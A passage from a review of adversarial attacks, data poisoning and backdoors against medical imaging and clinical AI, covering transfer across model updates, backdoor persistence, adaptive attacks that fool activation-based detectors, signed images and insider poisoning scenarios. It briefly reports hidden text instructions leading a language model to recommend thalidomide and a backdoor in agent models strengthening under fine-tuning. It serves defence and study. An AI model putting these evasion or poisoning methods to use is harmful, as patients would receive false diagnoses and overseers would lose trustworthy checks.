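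Patterns designed to produce a particular answer worked less consistently across network designs. A pattern meant to make the classifier label X-rays as normal succeeded on 94% to 100% of images with each of three designs. A pattern meant to make it label skin lesions as melanoma succeeded on about 95% of images with two of the designs but on only 10% with the third, barely more than random noise.

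The attacker in this experiment needs the target model's weights because the algorithm computes gradients through that model. Minagi and colleagues did not test whether a pattern made for one version fools the next. Their result implies that someone who obtains the new version's weights can make a new pattern without any new medical data. They consider such access realistic because developers often publish medical models as open source.

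Training from random weights offers some protection. When Minagi and colleagues trained models this way and doubled the size of the pattern, patterns made from photographs changed 50% of answers on skin images and 22% on X-rays. On retinal scans they changed 75%, as many as patterns made from the medical images did. Training from random weights also lowered accuracy on skin images from 87.7% to 79.2%, but hardly changed it on X-rays and retinal scans. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that developers consider random starts, but only alongside other defences and if performance does not drop much. In their own experiments, random starts improved security most for the retinal classifiers, but also reduced their performance on clean images the most.

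### Retraining with a new random seed

The smallest change between versions is retraining the same design on the same archive with a new random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the records. In the table, the pairs with random starts and a shared design differ in roughly this way, and attacks still pushed the target model's performance below chance on all three tasks.

Outside medicine, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks on a file-type classifier succeeded 90% of the time against the original weights and 35% of the time after retraining with a new seed. Retraining with a new seed may therefore stop many individual attacks without making the model safe.

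A backdoor should survive this kind of update because the poisoned records are still in the archive. Tamang's X-ray backdoor had an average success rate of 98.9% over five training runs, so it can't have failed in any of them.

### Adding data

Developers who add a year of new scans usually keep the old ones. The separate training sets in Bortsova and colleagues' experiment had no images in common, so they differ more than the old and new versions of a growing archive. An attack prepared on a model trained on the old version would probably damage the new model's performance by an amount between those measured for shared and separate training sets. For randomly initialized retinal classifiers of the same design, that would be an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.56.

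This estimate assumes that the new scans resemble the old ones. Both sets came from the same collection, but a hospital's new scans may come from different machines or patients, which could reduce transfer further.

A backdoor may survive if the developer retrains from scratch on the larger archive, as it did when Souly and colleagues added clean text to their language models' training data. Tamang's experiments don't establish whether the same is true for medical images.

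### Fine-tuning the old version

A fine-tuned version starts from its predecessor's weights, so the two should be more alike than models trained separately. Indirect evidence suggests that attacks carry over between them. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) took snapshots of a network during the last few passes through its training data and found that adversarial examples made on one snapshot remained partly effective against later ones. A long round of fine-tuning on new scans could change the weights more than those few passes did.

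Backdoors can fade under fine-tuning. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) tracked backdoors through up to 15 updates of classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. At each update, they fine-tuned the model on clean images after rotating the digits a further 4 degrees or shifting the colours of the photographs. Without updates, accuracy on digits would have dropped from 99% to 46%, so the model had to adapt, much as a clinical model must when a hospital changes scanners.

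The attacker poisoned the data only once, usually 10% of it, with one of three triggers: a patch, a faint overlay or a slight warping of the image. Li and colleagues counted how many later updates each backdoor survived with a success rate above 50%. All three backdoors faded while clean accuracy held steady. Backdoors planted in the original training usually lasted longer than those planted during an update. Backdoors with more visible triggers also lasted longer, while larger changes in the data made them fade faster.

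They analysed the process mathematically for models whose loss has a single lowest point, like the bottom of a bowl. If the clean and poisoned losses curve equally steeply, the poisoned weights lie within this distance of the clean ones:

$$\|\theta_{\text{poisoned}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}\| \le \frac{\alpha\, g}{\sigma}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the poisoning rate, $g$ is the size of the poisoned loss's gradient at the clean weights and $\sigma$ is the curvature. Training on clean data moves the weights back to the minimum of the bowl-shaped loss, and the bound on the number of steps grows with the poisoning rate. The experimental results only partly agreed with this, because raising the poisoning rate made a backdoor last longer up to a point, after which it faded sooner. A neural network's loss has many minima, so training on clean data may not return the network to the weights it would have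 had without the poison.

Raising the training step size from 0.005 to 0.5 removed the backdoors quickly, but left accuracy on photographs at 60% instead of 92%. When Li and colleagues raised the step size gradually to 0.5 and lowered it again within each update, accuracy stayed at 91%, and a single update usually removed the backdoor. A hospital that fine-tunes with very small steps to preserve accuracy might therefore leave a backdoor in place.

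These results come from experiments with small, simple images and an attacker who stops after one attempt. Li and colleagues found that backdoors last longer if the attacker keeps poisoning the new data, which an insider could do. In an earlier experiment on language models that act as agents, fine-tuning made a dormant backdoor more active rather than weakening it.

### A new architecture or base model

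Bortsova and colleagues found that changing the architecture weakened transferred attacks in almost every comparison, but the attacks often remained effective. An attack transferred between two pretrained retinal classifiers with different architectures still lowered the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.24. A developer who changes the architecture but again starts from ImageNet weights may therefore gain less protection than expected. Switching to a base model with different pretraining might help more, though the study compared only ImageNet pretraining with random initialization.

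Attacks that hide instructions in text don't depend on matching gradients. Lee and colleagues came close to testing successive releases by trying the thalidomide scenario in consultations with older and newer models from the same three companies. Claude 3 Haiku always refused to recommend the drug, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet usually recommended it. This shows that a later release can fail a test that an earlier one passed. It doesn't show that the company's models became less safe, because there were very few attempts, the models belong to different size classes and the researchers delivered the instructions differently.

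Replacing a base model removes a backdoor that is only in the old model's weights, but if the poisoned records are in the hospital's archive, the new model can learn the backdoor from them, though perhaps not equally well. In Afane and colleagues' tests, trigger words about eyesight worked far better on some language models than on others. A backdoor could therefore weaken when a hospital changes its base model and return in full after the next change.

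### Detectors that depend on internal activations

Many image networks are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Suppose that in a new version, the weights into one such unit are multiplied by 1.5 and the weights out of it are divided by 1.5. The network then gives exactly the same diagnoses, but the unit's activations are 1.5 times as large.

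A detector that relies on those activations could fail badly on a new version. Suppose the activations of clean records roughly follow a bell curve, and the hospital's threshold flags the most extreme 1%. If the new version spreads the activations 1.5 times as widely, the same threshold flags about 8.6% of clean records, so the false alarms in an archive of a million clean records rise from 10,000 to about 86,000. If the spread shrinks by that factor instead, the threshold flags only about one clean record in 10,000, and it would probably miss many poisoned records as well.

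This argument rests on arithmetic rather than an experiment on a clinical detector. Methods such as Tamang's avoid this failure by recalculating their scores for each model. But a hospital that sets a new threshold for each version needs a set of records it knows are clean.

Li and colleagues found a related problem in Neural Cleanse, a tool that scans a finished model for backdoors. For each label, it looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to every image. A label that needs an unusually small change is suspicious, because the change may be the trigger. The tool scores how far the label stands out from the rest, and a score above 2 counts as evidence of a backdoor.

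After fine-tuning has weakened a trigger, there may be no small change that works on every image, so Li and colleagues tried having Neural Cleanse require success on only half of them. The average score of clean models then rose to 2.27, which means the scanner would wrongly classify a typical clean model as backdoored. With TABOR, a similar tool, the average for clean models was 3.31 when a change had to work on only a quarter of the images. Thresholds can therefore fail after an update even when a detector examines a model's answers rather than its activations, as Neural Cleanse does.

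### How fine-tuning can undo robustness

Ordinary fine-tuning can lead an adversarially trained model to rely on fragile features again, because those features still help predict the labels of unaltered records.

The task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, with one clear sign and 10,000 weak features of average size 0.03, shows how little it takes. Suppose an adversarially trained model uses only the clear sign, which contributes 3 points to the score. Fine-tuning then gives each weak feature a weight of just 0.01. Together, these features contribute on average

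$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.03 = 3$$

points in the right direction. When the clear sign is correct, the score of an unaltered patient rises from 3 to 6. But an attacker who reverses the weak features subtracts 3 points instead of adding them, so the score falls to 0 and the answer becomes a coin toss. Any larger weights would make most of the attacks succeed.

Bortsova and colleagues discuss an experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues in which adversarial pretraining on ImageNet made the final model more robust. But the fine-tuning was also adversarial, so the experiment doesn't show whether robustness survives ordinary fine-tuning. The calculation above shows how robustness could disappear, but not how quickly it would in a clinical network. It also suggests that the large training steps that erased Li and colleagues' backdoors might erase robustness, so the two defences could conflict.

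An update can raise average robustness and still expose some patients to attacks that the old version withstood. Suppose the old version withstands attacks on 50 of 100 scans, and the new version withstands attacks on 45 of those 50 and on 15 others. Robust accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, but five scans that were safe before are now vulnerable.

In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) found that when they replaced CIFAR-10 classifiers with more robust ones, the new versions misclassified some unaltered images that the old ones had classified correctly. Such errors are called negative flips and are the subject of *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). Angioni and colleagues extended the idea to attacked inputs, computing a new attack against each version instead of reusing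 old altered images.

They also proposed a form of adversarial training that discourages these losses. For each altered image, the developer minimises

$$\gamma L + \alpha D_{\text{src}} + \beta\, c\, D_{\text{old}}$$

where $L$ is the usual loss and $D_{\text{src}}$ is the difference between the outputs of the model in training and those of an existing robust model. $D_{\text{old}}$ is the same difference measured against the old version, and $c$ is 1 if the old version classifies the altered image correctly and 0 otherwise. The numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance. In their experiments, this reduced the losses more than competing methods did.

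If the old version contains a backdoor, the method could train the new version to preserve the attacker's false labels. A backdoored model gives the false label to a poisoned record that is still in the training set, and the formula would count that answer as correct. This follows from the formula, but Angioni and colleagues' experiments did not include poisoned data.

### Guarantees for one set of weights

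A mathematical guarantee of robustness applies to specific weights. In the earlier example of a linear X-ray classifier, an attack within the limit could shift the score by at most 1.0, so it could not change the diagnosis of a patient whose score is 1.2.

If retraining increases the size of the weights from 0.01 to 0.015, the maximum shift rises to 1.5 and the guarantee for that patient no longer holds. Checking that the weights have barely changed doesn't help much, because a change of only 0.001 in each weight could shift the patient's score by up to 10 even without an attack. Each of the 10,000 pixels has a brightness of up to 1, so each can contribute up to 0.001 to the shift. The effects of real changes would mostly cancel out, but a guarantee must hold in the worst case.

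The developer can recalculate the guarantee for each release, which is easy for a linear classifier and much harder for a deep network. Similarly, the guarantee from partitioned training, the voting scheme that defends against poisoned records, covers a new version only if the developer keeps the parts of the archive separate, recounts the votes and doesn't start every model from the same old version.

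### Whether an update favours the defender

Updates do not necessarily help defenders, because they break defences as well as attacks that depend on the old weights. A detector, for example, may stop working after one update. Attacks and defences that depend on something outside the model can last. Signed files still offer protection after an update, but a poisoned archive can also corrupt every version that a developer trains on it.

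Some defences work independently of the model. With a digital signature, a scanner uses a secret key to compute a code from the image file, and the hospital checks the code with a matching public key. If someone changes a single pixel by one grey level, the check fails regardless of which classifier version the hospital uses.

A signature proves only that the file hasn't changed since the scanner signed it. It would not reveal a patch stuck on the camera lens, and a dishonest clinic could sign its own manipulated images if it controlled the key. Routine resizing or compression also breaks the signature, so the hospital has to check it before processing the file. Bortsova and colleagues add that DICOM, the standard format for medical images, was designed before security was a concern and has serious gaps.

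Provenance records, which show who submitted each training record and when, also remain useful after an update. They can't establish whether a diagnosis is true, and an insider's false report would still have a genuine origin. But if a hospital later discovers that one account planted 250 records, it can delete everything from that account without finding each poisoned record. It also needs to know which versions inherited weights from a model trained on those records, since deleting the records doesn't remove their effect on the weights. These benefits and limits follow from how the methods work, and a hospital trial would be needed to show how well people maintain the keys and records.

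Updates also help attackers, because an old version is a better surrogate for the current model than most they could build themselves. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) considers an attacker who has the weights of every earlier version and combines them to attack the current one. It studies how to choose the training data of successive versions so that such attacks transfer less well. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several surrogates made attacks much more likely to transfer, even when the attacker had to train them all. Leaked weights may therefore remain useful to attackers after a hospital replaces its model.

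None of these studies follows successive releases of a deployed clinical model. A developer could run such a study by saving every release and testing each new one on the same scans. Reusing the altered images made for earlier releases would show whether old attacks still work. The developer would also need to compute new attacks against each release to learn whether it had become more robust, since a model can withstand every old altered image and still fail on new ones. To measure how long backdoors last, the developer could plant a harmless one in a private copy of the first release and apply the same updates to it.

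## Tests of adversarial training and other defences against altered inputs

In a 2021 experiment, researchers trained three classifiers to recognise malignancy in lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. Small changes to the pixels cut accuracy from 75% to 26% on CT scans, from 76% to 24% on mammograms and from 94% to 6% on MRI scans. The researchers then tried adversarial training, with adversarial examples making up half of each batch. This raised accuracy on attacked images by up to 43, 36 and 73 percentage points respectively, but it helped less against larger pixel changes. Classifiers trained on very large changes did badly on all images, altered or not.

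### Accuracy before and after adversarial training

For their survey, Dong and colleagues compared several kinds of adversarial training on retinal photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues tested five collections of medical images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. Both teams used AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and is harder to withstand than any one of them. The table also includes two sets of heart tracings from *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, where the model averages the outputs of a group of networks.

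| Task | Dataset | ε | Attack | Clean score, before → after | Robust score, before → after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease, 2 classes | Messidor | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 71.3 → 58.8 | 0.0 → 42.1 | Dong and colleagues |
| Diabetic eye disease, 4 grades | Messidor | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 50.0 → 46.7 | 0.0 → 28.3 | Dong and colleagues |
| Skin lesions, 2 classes | ISIC | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 64.9 → 61.2 | 1.6 → 34.8 | Dong and colleagues |
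| 14 chest findings (AUROC) | ChestX-ray14 | 8/255 | PGD | 71.0 → 71.4 | 11.7 → 35.5 | Dong and colleagues |
| Outlining the lungs (Dice) | COVID-19 X-rays | 8/255 | PGD | 98.8 → 98.1 | 24.6 → 86.0 | Dong and colleagues |
| Tissue type (balanced accuracy) | PathMNIST | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 88.6 → 76.1 | about 0 → 57–74* | Mouton and colleagues |
| Retinal scans (balanced accuracy) | OctMNIST | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 82.9 → 72.6 | about 0 → 57–74* | Mouton and colleagues |
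| Heart rhythm, 1 channel | PhysioNet 2017 | 50† | PGD | 83.8 → 83.4 | 2.8 → 53.3 | *Decorrelative network architecture* |
| Heart rhythm, 12 channels | CPSC 2018 | 0.05† | PGD | 80.3 → 58.4 | 13.5 → 21.8 | *Decorrelative network architecture* |

\* This is the range across all five collections. † The two sets of tracings use different scales, so their budgets can't be compared with each other or with those for images.

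All scores run from 0 to 100 and show accuracy unless labelled otherwise in the table. PGD stands for projected gradient descent. Balanced accuracy is the share of each class that the model gets right, averaged over the classes. The Dice score measures how much the model's outline overlaps with the correct one.

Robust accuracy usually rises a great deal, but often to a level no hospital would accept. With two possible diagnoses, 42.1% is worse than guessing at random. The retinal results are also imprecise, because Dong and colleagues used 960 of their 1,200 photographs for training, and the remaining 240 give each accuracy a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 71.3% to 58.8%, a difference of 30 photographs, but it could explain the fall from 50.0% to 46.7%, a difference of eight.

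A small drop in accuracy under attack can be misleading too. MART, a variant of adversarial training, scored 55.0% on clean retinal photographs and 49.2% under the strongest attack. If half the eyes were diseased, a classifier that labelled every eye as diseased would score a similar 50%, and no attack could change its output.

Larger networks did better on both measures. On the four-grade retinal task, an adversarially trained Wide-ResNet had 57.9% clean accuracy, compared with 63.7% for an ordinary Wide-ResNet. An ordinary ResNet-18 had 50.0%, so a hospital that replaced it with the adversarially trained Wide-ResNet would see accuracy rise and might not notice the loss from adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design on everyday photographs, and also finds a substantial loss of clean accuracy.

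Protection was much better against attackers without the model's weights. On the two-class retinal task, images altered to fool a different network cut the ordinary classifier from 71.3% to 10.4%, but the adversarially trained one only from 58.8% to 55.8%. (An attacker who adversarially trained the surrogate as well might do more damage.)

Some of the highest scores under attack come from a vision-language model. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) combined adversarial fine-tuning with adversarial reinforcement learning, and its best version scored 91.5% on clean medical images and 84.5% on images altered by projected gradient descent. Models with standard fine-tuning fell to about 25% under attack. The attacks altered only the images, so the results do not show whether the model resists instructions hidden in text.

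### When clean accuracy falls

Mouton and colleagues investigated why adversarial training lowers accuracy by repeating the mislabelled-image experiment of Ilyas and colleagues on medical data. Classifiers trained only on altered, mislabelled images reached a balanced accuracy of 81.6% on ordinary chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%, and 59.2% on tissue images with nine classes, where guessing gives 11%. Fragile features therefore help to classify medical images, and a model loses that help when adversarial training steers it away from them. The loss in accuracy was between 2 and 12 percentage points across the five collections.

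Several clinical experiments found no such loss of clean accuracy. Dong and colleagues saw none on chest X-rays, and a variant of adversarial training called HAT raised clean accuracy on two-class skin images from 64.9% to 68.6%. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on lung ultrasound but not on X-rays or mammograms.

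One reason may be that the ordinary models in these comparisons were not very good. Dong and colleagues trained on 8,000 of the 112,120 images in ChestX-ray14 and reached an AUROC of 0.71, while Bortsova and colleagues reached 0.78 with pretrained networks and far more of the images. Adversarial training can act like extra data when real data are scarce, as Tsipras and colleagues found with photographs. But *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2020) reports that for medical images, robustness and good performance are incompatible when data are limited. A developer can't tell from the size of the dataset whether adversarial training will improve performance or reduce it.

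The 2020 paper's remedy is *dual batch normalisation*. Many networks rescale their activations using the average and spread of the images they are processing. Altered images have different averages from clean ones, so mixing the two distorts the statistics for both. The dual version keeps separate statistics for each kind, and it improved classification on all the datasets tested. But images in deployment aren't labelled as clean or altered, so a developer should measure robust accuracy with the statistics that the hospital will use.

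Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, report a 12% drop in clean accuracy on skin images and a 58% drop in the success of evasion attacks. The second figure is nearly impossible to interpret because they give no perturbation budget. They probably trained against a weak attack, since their training took only 1.8 times as long as usual, and training against ten-step attacks should take about eleven times as long.

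### Changes the model did not train on

Adversarial training prepares a model for one kind of change, up to a set size. The chest X-ray classifier in the table was trained on changes of up to 8/255. A second version, trained on changes half as large, did better on clean images (an AUROC of 0.736 versus 0.714) but worse under the 8/255 attack (0.304 versus 0.355). On heart tracings from PhysioNet, the adversarially trained group of networks got 79% right under the smallest attack, then 53%, 26% and 10% as the maximum change grew to ten times that size.

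A different search method can also find changes that training missed. On the four-grade retinal task, HAT had the same clean accuracy as standard adversarial training, 46.7%. At 8/255, its accuracy was 13.3% against the fast gradient sign method and 11.3% against projected gradient descent. Against AutoAttack it was only 1.7%, compared with 28.3% for standard adversarial training. A developer who had tested only with the first two attacks would have overestimated HAT's robustness. However, AutoAttack is slow, taking 739 seconds on the retinal photographs in Dong and colleagues' timings, compared with 23 seconds for projected gradient descent.

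The pixel limit leaves out many changes that are natural to a particular kind of scan. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* (Dietrich and McShannon, 2026) introduces two attacks on ultrasound images of thyroid nodules. One adds speckle noise around the nodule's edge, and the other shifts parts of the image's frequency pattern. Training a model against faint pixel noise gives no assurance that it will withstand either attack.

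Mouton and colleagues tested their models on images with accidental changes, including blur, noise, compression and altered contrast. Adversarial training raised balanced accuracy on these images from 24.9% to 45.8% for tissue and from 27.7% to 60.9% for retinal scans, and it helped on every collection except the chest X-rays. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, however, found that adversarially trained models remained sensitive to a change in contrast alone. Both findings can hold, because an average over many kinds of corruption can hide a failure on one.

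Martínez-Martínez and colleagues proposed a method that adds contrast-shifted copies of each image to adversarial training and penalises the model when its predictions for the clean, shifted and attacked versions differ. It was usually the best or second-best method under both attacks and contrast shifts. But training used the same kind of shift as the test, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would handle images from a new scanner that differs in some other way.

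### Other hospitals and small groups of patients

Robustness weakens when a model moves to a new hospital. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) trained classifiers on lymph-node tissue from four hospitals and tested them on a fifth. Adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 1% to 83% at the original hospitals and from 0% to 61% at the new one. Accuracy on unaltered images from the new hospital stayed high, perhaps because differences in staining and scanning resemble the pixel changes the classifiers had trained on.

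Results on clean X-rays were similar. In the 2020 study of dual batch normalisation, a robust model trained on one American collection did about as well as an ordinary model on 22,433 X-rays from another. It also did better than a model given conventional adversarial training. So there is little evidence that robust models generally do worse on clean images from other sites. However, given the 22-point gap in the tissue experiment, a hospital should not rely on the robust accuracy a vendor measured elsewhere.

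Evidence on small groups is more limited and comes from everyday photographs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *To be Robust or to be Fair* that an adversarially trained network correctly classified 93% of unaltered car images and 67% of attacked ones, but 65% and 17% of cat images. Each class had the same number of training images, and ordinary training did not produce such gaps. Recognising the harder class probably depends more on features that an attacker can reverse.

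These are classes of object rather than groups of patients. If the same happens in medicine, the loss would be greatest for diseases with faint signs and for groups in whom a disease looks less typical. A small group would barely affect the average, so a developer would have to measure clean and robust accuracy for each group. With 30 patients in a group, even a 10-point loss would be hard to tell from chance.

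### Missed cases among 10,000 patients

The balanced accuracy of Mouton and colleagues' retinal classifier fell from 82.9% to 72.6% after adversarial training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the sensitivities for each class. If sensitivity for diseased patients equalled this average, a clinic screening 10,000 people, 10% of whom had retinal disease, would detect 829 of the 1,000 diseased patients with the original model and 726 with the adversarially trained one.

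| | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 829 | 726 |
| Missed | 171 | 274 |

Even without an attack, the robust model misses 103 more patients. If it also wrongly flagged another 10.3% of the 9,000 healthy people, there would be about 930 extra false alarms. At a prevalence of 1%, it would miss about 10 more patients rather than 103.

The real number for any one disease could be very different, because the average covers four classes, one of which is healthy eyes. If the whole loss fell on a single disease, sensitivity for that disease would drop by 41 points, and the model would miss 412 more of every 1,000 patients who have it. A developer could recover some of these cases by lowering the threshold for a positive result, but this would cause more false alarms. Mouton and colleagues also used tiny images, and the loss on full-size scans might be smaller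 or larger.

Now suppose an attacker alters the scans of some diseased patients to hide the disease. The ordinary model misses essentially all of these. The robust model still detects a share $r$, somewhere between 57% (the lowest robust accuracy across the five collections) and 72.6% (its own clean accuracy). If the attacker reaches a share $q$ of diseased patients, the two models detect equally many when

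$$q = \frac{10.3}{10.3 + r}$$

with $r$ in percentage points. This gives a $q$ of between 12% and 15%. The attacker would have to alter the scans of at least 120 of the 1,000 diseased patients before the robust model detected more disease overall. Prevalence makes no difference to this share.

Nobody knows how often such attacks happen, but it is hard to imagine that many inside one hospital's screening programme. The answer could change when clinics submit images to an insurer for payment, because a dishonest clinic might alter a large share of its images. The clinic would usually want false findings rather than missed ones, so the insurer would need to do the same calculation for specificity. Counting cases also treats accidental and deliberate misses as equally bad, which someone protecting a likely target of sabotage might reject.

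Poor image quality may be a stronger reason than attacks to use the robust model. On corrupted retinal scans, it scored 33 points higher than the ordinary model. If about a quarter of a clinic's scans were as degraded as the test images, that gain would offset the robust model's loss on the rest. However, Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train the ordinary model on corrupted images, which might have provided much of the same benefit with fewer resources.

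### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers often test a defence by altering images to fool the undefended model, then checking whether the same images fool the defended one. Success shows only that the defence stops those particular images. A defence changes which alterations work, and an adaptive attacker looks for ones that fool the defended model.

In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) rebuilt five published defences. They first confirmed that each defence performed about as its designers had reported, then attacked it with full or partial knowledge of how it worked. The table gives accuracy for the classification tasks.

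| Defence | Images | Clean | Original attack, no defence | Original attack, with defence | Adaptive attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unusual activations (MGM) | Chest X-rays | 95.2% | 0% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Ensemble with adversarial training | Lung CT | 84.7% | 0% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Built-in denoiser | Chest X-rays | 85.5% | 30.1% | 43.2% | 3% |
| Radial basis function layers | Chest X-rays | 84.6% | 62.3% | 50.0% | 22.9% |
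| Detector with adversarial training (GMM) | Chest X-rays | 79.5% | 0% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| Detector with adversarial training (GMM) | Retinal scans | 99% | 0% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

The MGM detector fits a bell-shaped distribution to the activations that clean images produce in the network's last hidden layer, and flags any image whose activations would be improbable. Levy and colleagues added a second goal to the attack, which was to keep the activations near the centre of that distribution. In the notation of the earlier sections, the attacker looks for

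$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \lambda\,\|a(x+\delta) - \mu\|_2^2$$

where $a$ is the activations, $\mu$ their average on clean images and $\lambda$ the weight given to avoiding detection. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0, so it rated the altered images as more normal than real ones. A defender could respond by flagging images that look too normal, but the attacker could then aim for an ordinary distance from the centre.

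Two of the defences included adversarial training, and one of them, an ensemble of networks, still fell to 0%. Levy and colleagues calculated a single-step attack for each network and averaged the changes. The success of such a simple attack suggests that the ensemble was poorly trained. Its designers had included adversarial examples in the training set, and if they computed these in advance, the examples would have stopped being the most damaging ones as the weights changed. Properly run adversarial training is tested more fairly than most defences, since testers normally compute new attacks against the final weights.

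Some of the figures need caution. For the ensemble and the radial basis function layers, Levy and colleagues replaced the published networks because they performed poorly on clean images. The radial basis function layers made the original attack on X-rays more effective, which suggests a weakness in that defence even against attacks not adapted to it. For the denoiser, where the attacker had no access to the weights, they chose the most effective altered images before testing them on the target. If that meant dropping some patients' images, the 3% overstates how reliably the attack works.

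Even so, large drops in all five defences are strong evidence against trusting a test with a fixed attack. An adaptive attack can prove that a defence can fail, but if it doesn't succeed, the testers may just not have looked hard enough. Developers also have to repeat the test for each release, because an update can remove robustness.

### Ensembles of dissimilar networks

Averaging attacks on separate networks produces an effective attack when the networks share weaknesses. Wiedeman and Wang tried two methods of training electrocardiogram networks to have different weaknesses.

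*Decorrelation* compares the features in the last hidden layers of two networks. A linear formula predicts one network's features from the other's, and $R^2$ is the share of their variation that it explains. Training adds the penalty

$$-\log(1 - R^2)$$

which is zero when the formula explains nothing and grows without limit as the features become predictable from each other. *Fourier partitioning* splits the heart tracing by frequency and gives each network a different band, so that the networks can't all rely on the same patterns. Decorrelation added about 10 minutes to roughly six hours of training per network, and partitioning added almost nothing.

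These ensembles kept their accuracy on clean tracings but were not accurate under strong attack. On the 12-channel tracings, the ordinary ensemble and the one using both methods each had 80.3% clean accuracy, and each fell to 0% under an attack three times as strong as the one in the first table. The methods did improve the ensemble's ability to flag predictions that might be wrong. When dissimilar networks disagree about a tracing, the ensemble can report high uncertainty and pass the case to a cardiologist.

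Wiedeman and Wang scored this as the chance that the ensemble is either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, averaged over all possible thresholds for "certain". Under the same strong attack, the score rose from 44.7% for the ordinary ensemble to 76.1% for the dissimilar one. On clean tracings it fell from 77.9% to 71.5%, even though accuracy did not change. The dissimilar ensemble would therefore refer more clean tracings to cardiologists that it had read correctly, or fail to refer more that it had misread.

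In a simulated clinic where attackers had altered half the tracings, doctors took the cases the ensemble was least certain about and were assumed to get them all right. The dissimilar ensemble left the fewest errors on the 12-channel data. Wiedeman and Wang attacked all the networks together, but an attacker who knows the referral rule would also try to make them agree on the same wrong answer, just as Levy and colleagues steered activations past the detector.

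A simpler form of referral may also help with ordinary errors. In the 2021 cancer-imaging experiment, the classifier was more likely to misclassify an image, even without an attack, if a very small change could flip its answer. Setting aside the most sensitive fifth of the test images raised accuracy on the rest by 4 to 6 percentage points.

### Signed images

Levy and colleagues conclude that hospitals should stop trying to solve the problem with more machine learning and instead secure the network that stores and moves scans. They also recommend having scanners sign each image digitally, so that the classifier's computer can check that the file hasn't changed.

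Knowing the network's weights doesn't help an adaptive attacker defeat a signature check, because the check doesn't use them. The check also doesn't reduce the model's accuracy on unaltered images. The DICOM format already has a field for signatures, and some scanners can create them.

Signing protects an image only between the scanner and the point where someone checks the signature. An attacker who takes over the classifier's computer can alter the image after the check. The hospital must also reject unsigned files, since an attacker could otherwise delete the signature. That is difficult while only some scanners can sign images, and those from older machines or outside clinics would need another route. If the signature covers the pixels but not the patient's name and the date, an attacker could attach a genuine scan to the wrong patient.

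Signatures would help against a clinic that alters its own images only if the signing key were locked inside the scanner, where the clinic could not access it. They also do little against poisoning through false labels, because a radiologist writes the report after the scanner has signed the image, so an image with a valid signature can still have a false diagnosis.

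## Threat analyses, reported incidents and rules for medical devices

In nearly all the experiments so far, the researchers already held the images, records or weights they attacked. Abtahi and colleagues asked who could reach such data and weights in a working hospital. They built eight hypothetical attacks based on 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025.

| Target | What the attacker does | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
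|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia classifier | Plants 250–300 images among a million | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Clinical language model | Adds 100–200 biased ratings to 1,000–5,000 training examples | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | Gives the program false feedback | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Pathology classifier shared by 20–50 hospitals | Sends corrupted updates from one hospital | Over 1 year | Medium |
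| All models trained on a health system's notes | Sends 200–500 people to appointments with a script | Over 1 year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | Alters 500–1,000 of more than 100,000 past records | 3–5 years | Low |
| Triage in a crisis | Alters 300–500 past records | Over 1 year | Low |
| Model sold to 50–200 institutions | Plants 1,000–2,000 records at the supplier | Over 1 year | Medium |

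"Medium" means that studies in related fields support the scenario, and "low" means that the researchers extrapolated with significant uncertainty. They rated no scenario "high", which required studies relevant to health care.

The detection times are expert judgement, not measurements from real attacks. The paper's abstract gives a common range of 6 to 12 months, which matches only two of the eight scenarios. Other passages give 6 to 24 months, or 12 to 24 months or more.

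### Insiders with ordinary access

The main attacker in this analysis is an employee whose job includes adding data, such as a radiology technician, a research coordinator or a data analyst. This person can't change the model's code or reach the computers that train it. But someone who added five false images a day would plant 250 in ten working weeks, and a hospital can't block employees from adding data when their work requires it. Building its own model wouldn't protect the hospital, because the same employees would supply the data, and Abtahi and colleagues expect a hospital to have fewer security specialists than a large vendor.

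These jobs give an attacker different powers, though. A technician controls the image but usually not the diagnosis, which a radiologist writes, while an analyst who prepares the labels can change a diagnosis without touching the image. In the first scenario, the classifier learns to miss pneumonia in one demographic group. The analyst is the more plausible attacker there, because the simplest method is to label images of pneumonia from that group as healthy.

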